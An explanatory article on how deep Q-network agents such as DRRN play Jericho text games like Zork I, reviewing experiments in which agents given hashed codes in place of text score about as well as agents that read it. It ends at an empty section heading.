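# Blindfolded agents in text games: how much meaning deep Q-network agents use, and how they overfit to reward

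## Text games and the agents trained to play them

A text game is a computer game played entirely in words. The program prints a description of a scene, the player types a short command, and the program prints what happened. The genre, also called text adventure or interactive fiction, became popular in the early 1980s, largely through Infocom's *Zork I*, a treasure hunt in and under a white house. The game opens in a field west of the house, beside a small mailbox. If the player types "open mailbox", the program prints "Opening the small mailbox reveals a leaflet." If the player then types "take leaflet", it prints "Taken." Neither command earns points. A few moves later, the player earns 10 of the game's 350 points by climbing through a window at the back of the house into the kitchen.

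In the mid-2010s, these games began to interest researchers in reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning in which a program (the agent) learns by trial and error from a numerical reward. The agent reads and responds to a text game entirely in language, so progress in the game looked like evidence of language understanding. *Reading and Acting while Blindfolded* (Yao, Narasimhan and Hausknecht, 2021) tested that inference and found that a leading agent scored about as well when every text was replaced with a meaningless code. How that can happen depends on what the agent receives from the game software and what its training rewards.

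### Why the games looked like a test of language

The player of a text game cannot see the true state of the world, unlike a chess program, which sees the whole board. Narasimhan, Kulkarni and Barzilay (2015), in *Language Understanding for Text-based Games Using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, concluded that the player therefore has to understand the text to act. They built a small game, Home World, designed to require this understanding. It has four rooms, a vocabulary of 84 words and deliberately misleading quests. Given the quest "Not you are sleepy now but you are hungry now", the player should go to the kitchen and eat the apple rather than nap in the bedroom.

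The agents differed in how they turned text into numbers. One recorded only which words occurred, ignoring their order, and completed about 46% of the quests. Another recorded pairs of neighbouring words and completed 48%. A third used an LSTM, a neural network that processes words in sequence, and completed 100%. Random play completed around 10%. The gap arises because swapping "sleepy" and "hungry" in the quest above changes the right action but leaves the set of words the same.

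This result is clear, but it comes from a world whose designers made word order matter. The second game in the same study, Fantasy World, came from other developers and did not deliberately test word order, and the results there were less clear. The LSTM agent completed 96% of quests, the word-pair agent 97% and the plain word-set agent 82%, though the word-pair agent earned a much lower reward, partly because it fell off a bridge too often. So even in 2015, how much language an agent needed to understand depended a good deal on who had written the game and why.

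*A Survey of Text Games for Reinforcement Learning Informed by Natural Language* (Osborne, Nõmm and Freitas, 2021) reports that text games nevertheless gained wider acceptance as a language testbed after this work. The case for using commercial and hobbyist games rather than ones built for research is that their writers wrote for people and assumed what people know. *Interactive Fiction Games* (Hausknecht, Ammanabrolu and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a locked chest. A human player infers at once that there is a key somewhere, that the chest probably holds something useful, and that it would be worth coming back. An agent without this knowledge has no reason to prefer opening the chest to eating it. The same paper introduced Jericho, open-source software that connects learning agents to dozens of human-written games and passes on each game's own points as the reward. Most later experiments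 on *Zork I* and its relatives use Jericho.

People use meaning to play these games, but that does not show that a program must. A person is usually new to a game, whereas a reinforcement-learning agent plays the same one thousands of times.

### The game as a decision process

The standard formal description is the partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. Côté, Kádár and colleagues (2018), in *TextWorld*, write it as a tuple $(S, T, A, \Omega, O, R, \gamma)$. Applied to *Zork I*, with a whole command as one action, the symbols mean the following:

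- $S$ is the set of states. A state $s$ is the game's complete internal record: where the player stands, what the mailbox contains, whether the trap door is open.
- $A$ is the set of actions, here the text commands.
- $T(s' \mid s, a)$ is the probability that command $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$. Most commands have one certain outcome, but *Zork I* also has a thief who turns up at random.
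- $\Omega$ is the set of observations, meaning the texts that the game can return.
- $O$ gives the probability of each observation, given the current state and the last command.
- $R(s, a)$ is the reward, the change in score after the command.
- $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, is the discount factor. A point that lies $k$ steps in the future counts for $\gamma^k$ points now.

The agent tries to choose commands that maximise the expected value of $\sum_t \gamma^t r_t$, the discounted sum of rewards. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and the command. "Partially observable" means that the agent never observes the state $s$ directly. For example, the reply "Taken." could follow "take leaflet" or "take sword", and the agent can't distinguish the two situations from the reply alone.

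Experiments on Jericho reduce this problem by having the software also run "look" and "inventory" after each command. The agent's observation $o$ consists of the reply to the command, the description of the location and the list of things the player is carrying. It shows whether the player has the leaflet, but it omits changes in other rooms and anything the game's text does not mention.

### How DRRN scores a command

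The 2021 experiment centres on the Deep Reinforcement Relevance Network (DRRN). He, Chen and colleagues designed it in *Deep Reinforcement Learning with a Natural Language Action Space* (2015) for games that offer the player a menu of choices. One of their two test games offered at most four choices at a time, and the other at most nine. They also tested the network on paraphrased choices it had not seen in training, and concluded that it was extracting meaning rather than just memorising strings. Hausknecht and colleagues rebuilt the DRRN for Jericho, and Yao and colleagues used a version of that rebuilt network.

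DRRN first turns texts into vectors (lists of numbers), using one encoder, $f_o$, for the observation and another, $f_a$, for each command. Both are gated recurrent units (GRUs), networks that process a text one token at a time and update a vector at each token, so that the last vector represents the whole text. He and colleagues used separate networks because scene descriptions are long and complex while commands are often bare verb phrases, and their two-network design clearly outperformed single-network designs. In the Jericho version, $f_o$ consists of separate GRUs for the game's reply, the location, the inventory and the previous command.

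A further small network $g$ takes the two vectors end to end and returns a single number, the Q-value:

$$Q_\phi(o,a) = g\big([f_o(o);\, f_a(a)]\big)$$

Here $\phi$ is the set of trainable weights in the encoders and in $g$. The Q-value estimates the total discounted reward the agent will receive if it issues command $a$ after observation $o$ and then follows its usual policy. DRRN computes a Q-value for every command on a list of candidates and does not generate commands itself.

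To pick one, it draws at random with probabilities from the softmax formula:

$$\pi_\phi(a \mid o) = \frac{\exp Q_\phi(o,a)}{\sum_{a'} \exp Q_\phi(o,a')}$$

In a transcript that Hausknecht and colleagues published, their DRRN starts *Zork I* by giving "open mailbox" a Q-value of 15.78, "west" 13.64, "north" 12.94 and "south" 12.68. With these values, the formula gives "open mailbox" about an 82% chance of being chosen and "west" about 10%. Later, in the living room, "push rug" has a Q-value of 23.47 and "take all" 23.46, so the agent is about equally likely to choose either. This randomness lets the agent explore. At the beginning of training all Q-values are nearly equal, so it tries everything, and its choices become less random as the differences grow.

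### How it learns from points

The agent stores every move in a replay buffer. Each entry holds the observation $o$, the command $a$, the reward $r$, the next observation $o'$ and the commands available at that point. Training draws small batches from the buffer instead of using moves in order, because consecutive moves resemble each other and learning from them in sequence tends to be unstable. The Jericho version uses a prioritised buffer, which draws some entries more often than others.

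For each entry, training reduces the temporal-difference loss, or TD loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{TD}(\phi) = \Big(r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q_\phi(o',a') - Q_\phi(o,a)\Big)^2$$

The first two terms are a revised estimate, made one move later, after the reward is known. The last term is the old estimate, and the loss is the squared difference between the two estimates.

In the transcript, for example, DRRN stands behind the house with the kitchen window open and issues "west", which has a Q-value of 28.65. The move earns 10 points, and the best next command in the kitchen has a Q-value of 21.32. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a value that fits the numbers in the transcript, the revised estimate for "west" is $10 + 0.9 \times 21.32 = 29.19$. The gap from the old estimate is 0.54, and the loss is about 0.29. If the Q-values were stored in a table and the learning rate were 0.1, the entry for "west" would rise by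 a tenth of the gap, to 28.70. DRRN instead adjusts its weights $\phi$ slightly to reduce the gap, which also shifts the Q-values of other texts. Early in training, with all Q-values near zero, the same move would have produced a gap of about 10.

These updates, repeated many times, carry the value of the points backwards along the route. The first five commands on the way to the kitchen earn no points, but the best Q-values along the way are 15.78, 17.54, 19.56, 22.05, 25.55 and 28.65, each roughly nine tenths of the next.

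From the front of the house, "south" has a Q-value of 19.56 when the agent has the leaflet but only 12.68 when it doesn't, which is odd because the walk to the kitchen is the same and the leaflet plays no part in it. This agent had probably seldom gone south without first emptying the mailbox, so the value had accumulated along its usual path. The encoders learn only from gaps like the one above. The TD loss does not measure whether $f_o$ places two descriptions of the same room near each other, or whether $f_a$ treats "take" and "pick up" alike.

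### From 115 million commands to four

DRRN needs a list of candidate commands, but a game like *Zork I* gives the player only a blank prompt. Hausknecht and colleagues estimate that a 700-word vocabulary allows 240 billion four-word strings. The game's parser, which interprets typed commands, might recognise 100 million of these, and perhaps a hundred would have any effect at a given moment.

Jericho narrows this with templates, command patterns with up to two blanks, such as "put _ in _". *Zork I* has 237 templates and recognises 697 words, so the number of ways to fill them is at most

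$$237 \times 697^2 \approx 115 \text{ million.}$$

For comparison, Fantasy World in the 2015 study had 222 possible commands, made from 6 verbs and 37 objects. An agent that explored 115 million options by trial and error would spend nearly all its time on nonsense commands like "take north".

So Jericho offers help, which Hausknecht and colleagues frankly label handicaps and ask researchers to report. There are five:

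1. a fixed random seed, which makes the game respond identically every time to the same sequence of commands;
2. the ability to save the game's state and load it again at will;
3. the game's own templates and vocabulary;
4. access to the world object tree, the internal record of which object is where;
5. detection of changes in the world, which makes it possible to identify valid actions.

A valid action is a command that the parser accepts and that changes the game's state. Jericho finds all of them by brute force. It first saves the game's state, including the contents of memory and the position of the random-number generator. It then collects the objects within reach, either from the nouns in the text or from the object tree, and fills every template with every combination of them. It runs each resulting command in the game and compares the object tree before and after. It keeps commands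 that change the tree, such as "open mailbox", and discards those that don't, such as "eat mailbox". After each attempt, it restores the saved state. With ten objects in reach, this takes at most 23,700 trials, which a computer can easily run.

At the opening of *Zork I*, the list in Microsoft's *Jericho Quick-start* has four entries: "south", "open mailbox", "west" and "north".

Jericho occasionally misses a valid action because some changes in a game never show up in the object tree, and the quick-start guide describes the result as a best guess. The wording can also be strange, since Jericho can use any word that the parser links to an object. The transcript includes "take antiquity", presumably for the "elvish sword of great antiquity" above the trophy case. But these flaws are minor. Hausknecht and colleagues count working out which commands are valid among the main difficulties of a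 new game, for people as much as for programs. This handicap removes that difficulty and also reveals part of the hidden state.

DRRN needs the fifth handicap to get its candidate actions and the second to get the extra "look" and "inventory" texts without using a turn. Studies differ in whether they fix the random seed. Hausknecht and colleagues did not fix it in 2019, so the thief in *Zork I* remained unpredictable, but Yao and colleagues fixed it in their main experiments.

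### What the scores measure

Papers on Jericho report several scores that are easy to confuse. The final score is the agent's average over the last 100 episodes of training. An episode is one play of the game, from the start until the game ends or the agent reaches a step limit (100 valid actions in the 2019 runs). The maximum score is the best result in any episode. An agent that finds a treasure once and never again has a high maximum score and a low final score. The normalised score is either of these divided by the highest score the game allows, so that scores can be averaged across games. After normalising, one point in *Zork III*, which has only 7 points, counts as much as 50 points in *Zork I*.

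All of these come from the game the agent trained on. Osborne and colleagues list this single-game setting alongside two others: joint training on a set of related games, and zero-shot evaluation on games the agent has never seen. Only zero-shot evaluation would reveal that an agent had memorized one game.

Points are also a rough measure of performance. Phan, Mazeika and colleagues (2025) argue in *TextQuests* that game designers often awarded points to encourage exploration or replay, and that points track progress through the story poorly. Normalised scores can also be above zero for an agent that achieves nothing. In *Adventure*, another game in the Jericho set, the player starts with 36 of the 350 points, or about 10%.

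Hausknecht and colleagues tested four agents on thirty-two games in 2019 and averaged the normalised final scores.

| Agent | How it picks commands | Game steps | Average normalised score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | draws from 11 stock commands such as "north" and "take all" | 1,000 | 1.8% |
| NAIL | follows hand-written rules, with a language model's help | 1,000 | 4.9% |
| TDQN | estimates separate Q-values for templates and for words | 1 million | 6.1% |
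| DRRN | estimates a Q-value for each valid action | 1.6 million | 10.7% |

The agents did not compete on equal terms, and the paper does not claim that they did. NAIL used no handicaps and played each game once, without training on it. TDQN used the list of valid actions only as a hint during training and otherwise had to search the whole space of templates. Searching that space also made it prone to overestimating its Q-values, because the maximum of many noisy estimates tends to be too high. DRRN's lead over TDQN therefore reflects the value of the list more than any skill at reading. On *Zork I*, DRRN averaged 32.6 points, slightly less than the 35 awarded for reaching the kitchen and then the cellar.

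These figures are now out of date. *Dual-Scale World Models for LLM Agents Towards Hard-Exploration Problems* (Kim and Hwang, 2025) lists a score of 103.4 on *Zork I* for XTX, a later reinforcement-learning agent that returns to promising states and explores from there. It also lists scores between 44 and 73 for agents built on large language models, which needed only 1,000 steps. *An LLM Beat NetHack* (Kenny, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra won *NetHack*, a notoriously hard dungeon game, in September 2026, playing through a text terminal.

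Researchers still use Jericho, and still have agents play one game over and over. In *Actions Should EARN Their Credit*, Sun, Zhai and colleagues (2026) let a language-model agent play the same Jericho game for up to 70 episodes and had it replay its best stored route at the end, as long as the situation matched the record. Over the last four episodes, replay eliminated roughly four fifths of the usual calls to the language model for candidate commands.

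## Replacing the text with location names and hash codes

DRRN learns only from points, and we can't tell from its score whether the words helped it earn them. Yao and colleagues therefore changed the text and kept the rest of the agent the same. They trained one version on the full text and another, MIN-OB, with only the name of the current location in place of the observation. A third, HASH, received a meaningless code in place of every text. A fourth, INV-DY, keeps the text and adds a training task meant to preserve its meaning. If the score depends on understanding the text, MIN-OB and HASH should score lower than the version trained on the full text.

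### The set-up

The experiment used twelve Jericho games. Yao and colleagues left out games in which DRRN scores nothing, since removing the text could hardly lower the score there. Hausknecht and colleagues had sorted the Jericho games by difficulty for learning agents, and they classed six of the twelve as "possible", five as "difficult" and one, *Enchanter*, as "extreme".

Each agent trained on a single game, playing eight copies of it in parallel for 100,000 steps. If every copy made one move per step, as in the 2019 Jericho runs, each agent issued 800,000 commands, half as many as in 2019. Yao and colleagues trained three independent agents per game and version and averaged their scores, so the comparison of DRRN, MIN-OB and HASH uses 108 training runs.

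All versions chose from Jericho's list of valid actions, and the game's random seed stayed fixed. In the published code, *blindfold textgame* (Yao, Narasimhan and Hausknecht, 2021), a single command-line option switches the agent from DRRN to HASH, so the two train the same way except in how they turn text into vectors.

### MIN-OB keeps the words and drops most of the facts

In the living room of *Zork I*, the full observation mentions a doorway to the east, a door with strange gothic lettering, a trophy case and a large oriental rug, and then lists what the player is carrying. If the player types "move rug", the next observation reports a closed trap door underneath. MIN-OB receives "Living Room" both times. The commands still arrive as ordinary text, so its Q-value is

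$$Q^{loc}_\phi(o,a) = g\big([f_o(\mathrm{loc}(o));\, f_a(a)]\big)$$

where $\mathrm{loc}(o)$ is the name of the location and the encoders $f_o$ and $f_a$ are the same trainable networks as before.

This version was meant to isolate what the commands contribute. Some commands, such as the paper's example "pick gold", look promising in any scene. The list of valid actions also reveals facts about the game. If "unlock box" is on the list, there must be a locked box nearby. Microsoft Research's blog post on the experiment shows a list that includes "take off watch" although the observation has not mentioned a watch.

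### HASH keeps the facts apart and drops the words

HASH turns a text into a vector as follows:

1. The agent splits the text into tokens (words or pieces of words). Each token has an ID number, so the text becomes a sequence of integers.
2. Python's built-in hash function, $h$, turns the sequence into one integer. The same sequence always produces the same integer, and changing one token produces a quite different one.
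3. That integer becomes the seed of a random-number generator, $G$, which draws $d$ numbers from a normal (Gaussian) distribution. Those $d$ numbers are the vector.

Written as a formula, the encoder is $\hat f = G \circ h$, and the Q-value is

$$Q^{hash}_\phi(o,a) = g\big([\hat f(o);\, \hat f(a)]\big).$$

The vectors are random in that their contents have nothing to do with the text, but the same text always has the same seed and so gets the same vector. In the paper's illustration, the living-room observation becomes 0x6fc, "move rug" becomes 0x3a04, the observation with the trap door becomes 0x103b and "open trap" becomes 0x16bb. A person would find the game unplayable in this form. Training can't improve the codes, because the only trainable weights left are those of the small network $g$.

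What HASH loses is the relation between one text and another. A standard way to measure that relation is cosine similarity, the dot product of two vectors divided by the product of their lengths. It is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. Take "open mailbox" and "close mailbox", which differ in one word. A simple encoding that counts words would give them a similarity of 0.5, because they share one word of two. Suppose that HASH used only four numbers per vector and drew $(0.5, -1.2, 0.3, 0.9)$ for "open mailbox" and $(-0.7, 0.1, 1.4, 0.6)$ for "close mailbox". Then

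$$\cos = \frac{-0.35 - 0.12 + 0.42 + 0.54}{1.61 \times 1.68} \approx 0.18,$$

and that 0.18 is pure chance. With longer vectors, chance produces less and less similarity. For two independent Gaussian vectors of length $d$, the cosine averages 0 with a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{d}$. At $d = 128$ the standard deviation is 0.088, so about 95% of pairs fall between −0.17 and 0.17. "Open mailbox" is then no closer to "close mailbox" than to "kill troll with sword".

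The contrast is sharper for long texts. If two descriptions each have fifty distinct words and differ in only one, their word-count similarity is $49/50 = 0.98$, but their hash vectors still have a similarity of about 0.

This holds for any single text, but an observation consists of several. Gu, Yao and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting the Roles of "Text" in Text Games*, wrote out the HASH encoding in more detail and pointed out that it codes the game's response $o$, the inventory $i$ and the location description $l$ separately:

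$$[H(o),\, H(i),\, H(l)]$$

Here $H$ is the same hash encoder. Suppose two visits to the living room differ only in whether the player has the lantern. The inventory codes are unrelated, but the other two codes match. Since the three vectors have about equal length, the similarity of the two observations is about two thirds. If the player walks to another room with the same belongings, and the game prints a new response and description, the observations before and after the move have a similarity of about one third.

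Under HASH, different game situations can still share codes. The network $g$ can learn that a particular inventory is valuable and apply this in several rooms, and "north" has the same code wherever it appears. But $g$ can't use shared words to recognize that a new description is similar to an old one. When Gu and colleagues later gave an agent one code for the entire game state and no text encoder, its scores dropped sharply, which suggests that the shared codes matter.

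### The scores

The table gives the final scores of the three versions on each game, followed by their maximum scores. The maximum is also an average, taken over the best episode from each of the three training runs.

| Game | Highest possible | DRRN, final | MIN-OB, final | HASH, final | DRRN, maximum | MIN-OB, maximum | HASH, maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Balances* | 51 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
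| *Deephome* | 300 | 57 | 8.5 | 58 | 66 | 27 | 67 |
| *Detective* | 360 | 290 | 86.3 | 290 | 337 | 350 | 317 |
| *Dragon* | 25 | −5.0 | −5.4 | −5.0 | 6 | 3 | 7 |
| *Enchanter* | 400 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 40 | 30 |
| *Inhumane* | 90 | 21.1 | 12.4 | 21.9 | 45 | 40 | 45 |
| *Library* | 30 | 15.7 | 12.8 | 17 | 21 | 21 | 21 |
| *Ludicorp* | 150 | 12.7 | 11.6 | 14.8 | 23 | 21 | 23 |
| *Omniquest* | 50 | 4.9 | 4.9 | 4.9 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
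| *Pentari* | 70 | 26.5 | 21.7 | 51.9 | 45 | 45 | 60 |
| *Zork I* | 350 | 39.4 | 29 | 35.5 | 53 | 46 | 50 |
| *Zork III* | 7 | 0.4 | 0.0 | 0.4 | 4.5 | 4 | 4 |
| **Average, normalised** | | **0.21** | **0.12** | **0.25** | **0.38** | **0.35** | **0.39** |

HASH has a higher final score than DRRN on five games, is level with it on six, and has a lower score on one, *Zork I*. Its lead on *Deephome* and *Inhumane* is a point or less. Microsoft Research counts only three wins for HASH, presumably *Library*, *Ludicorp* and *Pentari*, the games the paper says HASH memorises better.

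These are "high scores", as the paper's abstract calls them, only by the standards of agents at the time. HASH collects a quarter of the available points on average, and a tenth on *Zork I*. All three versions of the agent get the same final score on *Balances*, *Enchanter* and *Omniquest*, so any difference in final score between agents that read the text and agents that don't must come from the other nine games.

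### Why MIN-OB finds high scores and can't repeat them

MIN-OB comes close to DRRN on maximum scores (0.35 against 0.38) but falls far behind on final scores (0.12 against 0.21). The extreme case is *Detective*, where MIN-OB's maximum score averages 350 points, more than either DRRN's or HASH's. A human-written walkthrough earns the same number in its first 100 steps, according to *Interactive Fiction Game Playing as Multi-Paragraph Reading Comprehension with Reinforcement Learning* (Guo, Yu and colleagues, 2020). Yet MIN-OB's final score averages 86.3, below the 113.7 averaged by the random agent of Hausknecht and colleagues, though that agent had 1,000 steps.

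Yao and colleagues attribute the gap to memory. In their account, MIN-OB finds good routes by chance but can't store them, because it can't distinguish situations that differ only in the details of the text. How this happens depends on whether the list of valid actions supplies the missing details.

The list of valid commands sometimes makes up for what the location name leaves out. Behind the house in *Zork I*, the way into the kitchen leads west through a window. In Hausknecht and colleagues' transcript, "west" is not on the list while the window is nearly shut and appears once the agent has opened it. MIN-OB receives "Behind House" in both situations, but it only needs to learn that "west" is a good command there, because "west" is listed only when the window is open. The TD loss also raises the value of "open window", since the best command on the next list is then worth more.

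The lantern is a harder case for MIN-OB. Gu and colleagues give the example of going down through the trap door, which leads to death without the lantern and to the underground part of the game with it. "Down" can be on the action list either way, and MIN-OB's input doesn't include the inventory, so it has to give "down" the same Q-value in both situations.

Suppose that in half of the stored attempts the agent had the lantern, with a revised estimate of 20, and in the other half it didn't, with a revised estimate of 0. The TD loss is then smallest at the value $q$ that minimises

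$$\tfrac12(20-q)^2 + \tfrac12(0-q)^2,$$

which is the average, $q = 10$. If the only alternative in the room has a Q-value of 12, the softmax formula makes the agent go down about 12% of the time, with or without the lantern. An agent that could see the inventory would go down nearly always with the lantern and almost never without it. MIN-OB also has little reason to fetch the lantern, since having it doesn't change the value of "down".

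An agent that picks the right command 12% of the time will still occasionally pick several right commands in a row. Training lasts at least a thousand episodes, so a lucky run is likely, and one per agent is enough for a high maximum score. Such luck has little effect on the final score.

This explanation doesn't cover everything. On *Deephome*, MIN-OB's maximum score is also far lower than DRRN's (27 against 66), so it doesn't find the good routes. *Detective* accounts for about half of MIN-OB's deficit in the average final score, but MIN-OB still trails without it. Over the other eleven games, DRRN averages 0.157 and MIN-OB averages 0.108, and MIN-OB doesn't beat DRRN on any game.

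The comparison with HASH is more informative than the comparison with DRRN. MIN-OB sees real words but few facts, and it scores about half as much as HASH, which sees no words but can tell apart any two texts that differ. For this kind of agent and training, telling situations apart helps more than knowing what they have in common. The experiment doesn't show how much MIN-OB gained from the wording of its commands, because the paper doesn't include a version with location names as observations and codes as commands.

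### How much of HASH's lead comes from *Pentari*

HASH has the best average final score of any version in the table, but this may not mean that the agent plays better without language. Gu and colleagues do describe its performance as "even slightly better".

Almost all of that lead comes from one game. On *Pentari*, HASH scores 51.9 of 70 points and DRRN 26.5, a normalised difference of 0.363. Adding up the differences over all twelve games gives 0.421, so *Pentari* accounts for about 86% of the total. Without it the averages are

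$$\text{DRRN: } \frac{2.152}{11} \approx 0.196, \qquad \text{HASH: } \frac{2.210}{11} \approx 0.201.$$

That is a difference of half a percentage point, and most of it comes from *Library*, where HASH leads by 1.3 points out of 30. Excluding *Pentari* reverses the order on maximum scores, with DRRN at 0.354 and HASH at 0.348.

The table has no error bars, and it needs them because there are only three runs per game. The paper lists separate runs for one entry, INV-DY's maximum on *Zork I*, and these scored 54, 94 and 113. Counting wins prevents one game from dominating the average, but it gives only weak evidence in HASH's favor. Leaving out ties, HASH wins five games and loses one. If each game were a coin toss, a split at least that lopsided, in either direction, would come up about 22% of the time. On the same assumption, a record as lopsided as MIN-OB's against DRRN, nine losses and three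 ties, would come up less than once in 200 times.

Still, HASH may really be better at *Pentari*. The game can be finished in 34 moves and gives a reward about every five moves, which should suit an agent that memorises. HASH's maximum score of 60 equals the human walkthrough's, while DRRN's maximum is only 45. Better memory can't fully explain the gap, because HASH found points that DRRN didn't find in any typical run.

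Other results suggest that DRRN's 26.5 is low for an agent that reads. Guo and colleagues had already listed *Pentari* scores of 50.7 for KG-A2C, which builds a graph of the objects mentioned in the text, and 44.4 for their own agent, which searches the observations for passages relevant to each command. These agents use different algorithms from DRRN, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of text, but it shows that an agent can read and still score about as much as HASH.

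*Multi-Stage Episodic Control for Strategic Exploration in Text Games* (Tuyls, Yao and colleagues, 2022) provides a more direct check. They reran plain DRRN on the same twelve games, also with three runs each, using a newer version of Jericho. For eight of the games, they added walkthrough commands missing from Jericho's list. DRRN's score on *Pentari* rose to 45.6, and its average over all games rose from 0.21 to 0.295.

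They didn't rerun HASH, which might have improved just as much, so the rerun doesn't show which agent is better. But changes in the software and the command list raised DRRN's average by about 0.085, more than twice HASH's lead of 0.035. On four of the five games that HASH had won in 2021, the rerun DRRN scored higher than HASH had.

In 2022, Gu and colleagues reprinted the 2021 scores for six of the games, with averages of 0.28 for DRRN and 0.34 for HASH. The gap is wider than it was over all twelve games, but it isn't new evidence for HASH, because the scores are the same and *Pentari* has more weight in an average of six. Over the other five games, the averages are 0.259 and 0.261.

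So the evidence supports the claim that HASH does equally well, not better, which is still surprising. In the late 2020 workshop version of the paper, Yao and colleagues called HASH "a strong baseline with no proper semantics", which is probably the most useful way to think of it. An agent that is supposed to benefit from language on these games, under these conditions, should at least beat HASH.

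### Needing meaning and using it

HASH shows that an agent doesn't need meaning to reach DRRN's score, but the table doesn't establish that DRRN ignores meaning. The HASH agent trained from scratch on codes, so it has different weights from the DRRN that trained on text, and the two could reach the same score by different means. Yao and colleagues are suitably cautious, concluding that current agents "might not be" making enough use of the language in the games.

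Researchers in natural language inference have argued over the same step. The task is to decide whether a premise makes a hypothesis true, makes it false or leaves it open. Programs trained on the hypotheses alone do far better than guessing, because the people who wrote the test sentences left patterns in them. For example, "sleeping" and "cat" often appear in the false hypotheses of one well-known dataset. Many researchers concluded that programs trained on the full input must be relying on these patterns too.

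Srikanth and Rudinger (2022) tested that conclusion in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*. Their hypothesis-only model got 70% right on this dataset, and the same type of model given the full input got 91%. They then picked examples that a model could solve through shortcuts and rewrote the premise so that the correct answer changed while the hypothesis stayed the same. For example, the hypothesis "A little girl is riding her ox in a desert" was false under the original premise, in which a girl walks an ox in a green field, but became true under the new premise, in which an ox carries the girl through the Sahara.

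The full-input model could have ignored the premise, but then it would have kept its old answer. Instead it mostly switched to the new one, with an accuracy between 75% and 90% for nearly every type of change. The exception was the change from "left open" to "true", where its accuracy was only 42%.

That finding doesn't hold for every model. In *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals*, Elazar, Paranjape and colleagues (2023) ran an automated version of the test on ten datasets and four tasks, replacing one part of the input with the same part of a randomly chosen example. Some models did rely on the shortcuts, depending mainly on the dataset. Adding more worked examples to GPT-3's prompt raised its accuracy but made it less attentive to the full input. A model can therefore score well whether or not it relies on shortcuts, and one has to test the trained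 model itself to find out if it does.

Hiding the premise lowers the language-inference model's score by 21 percentage points, so the premise must be contributing something. Hashing doesn't lower the text-game agent's average score, which makes it more plausible that DRRN gets little from meaning. The hashed and unhashed agents' scores also closely match on individual games. This also suggests that DRRN gets little from meaning, since two agents with really different methods would probably not get stuck at the same scores so often. But both may run into the same obstacles, such as a puzzle that neither solves by trial and error.

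Besides removing meaning, HASH keeps its vectors fixed, whereas DRRN's encoders keep changing while $g$ is trained on their output. Yao and colleagues suspect that fixed vectors make Q-learning easier. If they are right, the scores could be equal because a gain from the fixed vectors offsets a loss from the missing meaning. One way to separate these effects would be to freeze an encoder that still gives similar texts similar vectors, but the paper doesn't test this.

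Switching a DRRN trained on text to hash vectors in the middle of a game would not show whether it uses the text's meaning. The agent would presumably play badly, but as Elazar and colleagues explain, a model can fail on such an input either because it relied on the missing part or because it has never seen anything like that input.

The rewritten-premise test needs adapting too. One could place a trained DRRN in the living room, remove the lantern from the inventory text and see whether the Q-value of "down" falls. A fall would show that the agent distinguishes the two texts, but HASH could also do this if it had met both inventories in training, because they have different codes. A test for the use of meaning would need text that is new to the agent. If "lamp" replaced "lantern" in the game's text, HASH would receive a code it had never seen and could not connect to the old one. An agent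 that had learned what the words have in common should behave much as before. The 2015 DRRN study included a paraphrase test of this kind, but only on a single choice-based game, not on *Zork I* or its relatives. In the 2021 paper, the evidence on what DRRN's encoders learned comes from other tests, chiefly moving them to *Zork III*.

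## Why memorising is enough to score

The rule by which these agents learn uses texts only as labels. This is easiest to see in the original form of Q-learning, which keeps a table with one number for every pair of observation and command. Jain, Fedus and colleagues (2019), in *Algorithmic Improvements for Deep Reinforcement Learning applied to Interactive Fiction*, give the update for whole histories of play. With a single observation in place of the history, it is

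$$Q(o,a) \leftarrow Q(o,a) + \alpha\Big(r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(o',a') - Q(o,a)\Big),$$

where $\alpha$ is the learning rate. The bracket contains the same gap that DRRN's TD loss squares.

Now suppose that a second agent receives a code $\sigma(o)$ in place of every observation and $\tau(a)$ in place of every command, and that no two texts share a code. Its table $Q'$ always matches the first agent's:

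$$Q'(\sigma(o),\tau(a)) = Q(o,a).$$

The proof goes move by move.

1. Before the first move, both tables contain only zeros.
2. If the tables match before some move, the softmax formula gives each command the same probability in both, because it uses nothing but Q-values. With the same random draws, both agents pick the same command.
3. The software translates the code back, so the game receives the same command and returns the same reward and the same next situation.
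4. The maximum in the update runs over the same numbers, so the entry changes by the same amount in both tables. No other entry changes, because no two texts share a code. The tables therefore still match.

*Hidden Symmetries and Model Reduction in Markov Decision Processes* (2022) states the general version. A relabelling is a set of one-to-one maps that preserve the probability of every next state and reward, and the best policies of the relabelled process are those of the original under new names. Under this definition, a command can have a different name in every state. HASH doesn't vary names by state, but a table would work just as well if it did. *Continuous MDP Homomorphisms and Homomorphic Policy Gradient* (2022) uses a similar induction to show that the optimal Q-values agree. Both results concern the best possible play, and the four steps above also show that the renamed agent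 needs exactly as many moves to learn it.

MIN-OB fails the condition, because it gives one name to many situations.

### Three moves to the kitchen

Starting south of the house in *Zork I*, the last three moves into the kitchen are "east", "open window" and "west", and the final move earns 10 points. We assume that the episode ends there, that the agent takes this route three times, and that everything else is worth zero. We set $\gamma = 0.9$ and, to keep the numbers simple, $\alpha = 1$, so each update replaces the old value with the revised estimate.

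In the first episode, only "west" leads to a reward, and its value becomes 10. In the second, "open window" leads to a situation whose best command is worth 10, so its value becomes $0.9 \times 10 = 9$. In the third, the value of "east" becomes $0.9 \times 9 = 8.1$.

In an example with made-up codes, the agent issues command 0x19b after observation 0x3f6, receives 10 points and stores a value of 10 for that pair. Next time, it issues 0xc40 after 0x8a2, which leads to 0x3f6. The best value there is 10, so with a discount factor of 0.9 the agent stores 9 for the new pair. Issuing 0x2e7 after 0x51d leads to 0x8a2, so that pair gets 8.1.

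| Observation and command | Codes | After episode 1 | After episode 2 | After episode 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| South of the house, "east" | 0x51d, 0x2e7 | 0 | 0 | 8.1 |
| Behind the house, window ajar, "open window" | 0x8a2, 0xc40 | 0 | 9 | 9 |
| Behind the house, window open, "west" | 0x3f6, 0x19b | 10 | 10 | 10 |

None of this arithmetic involves a window.

### What the codes take away

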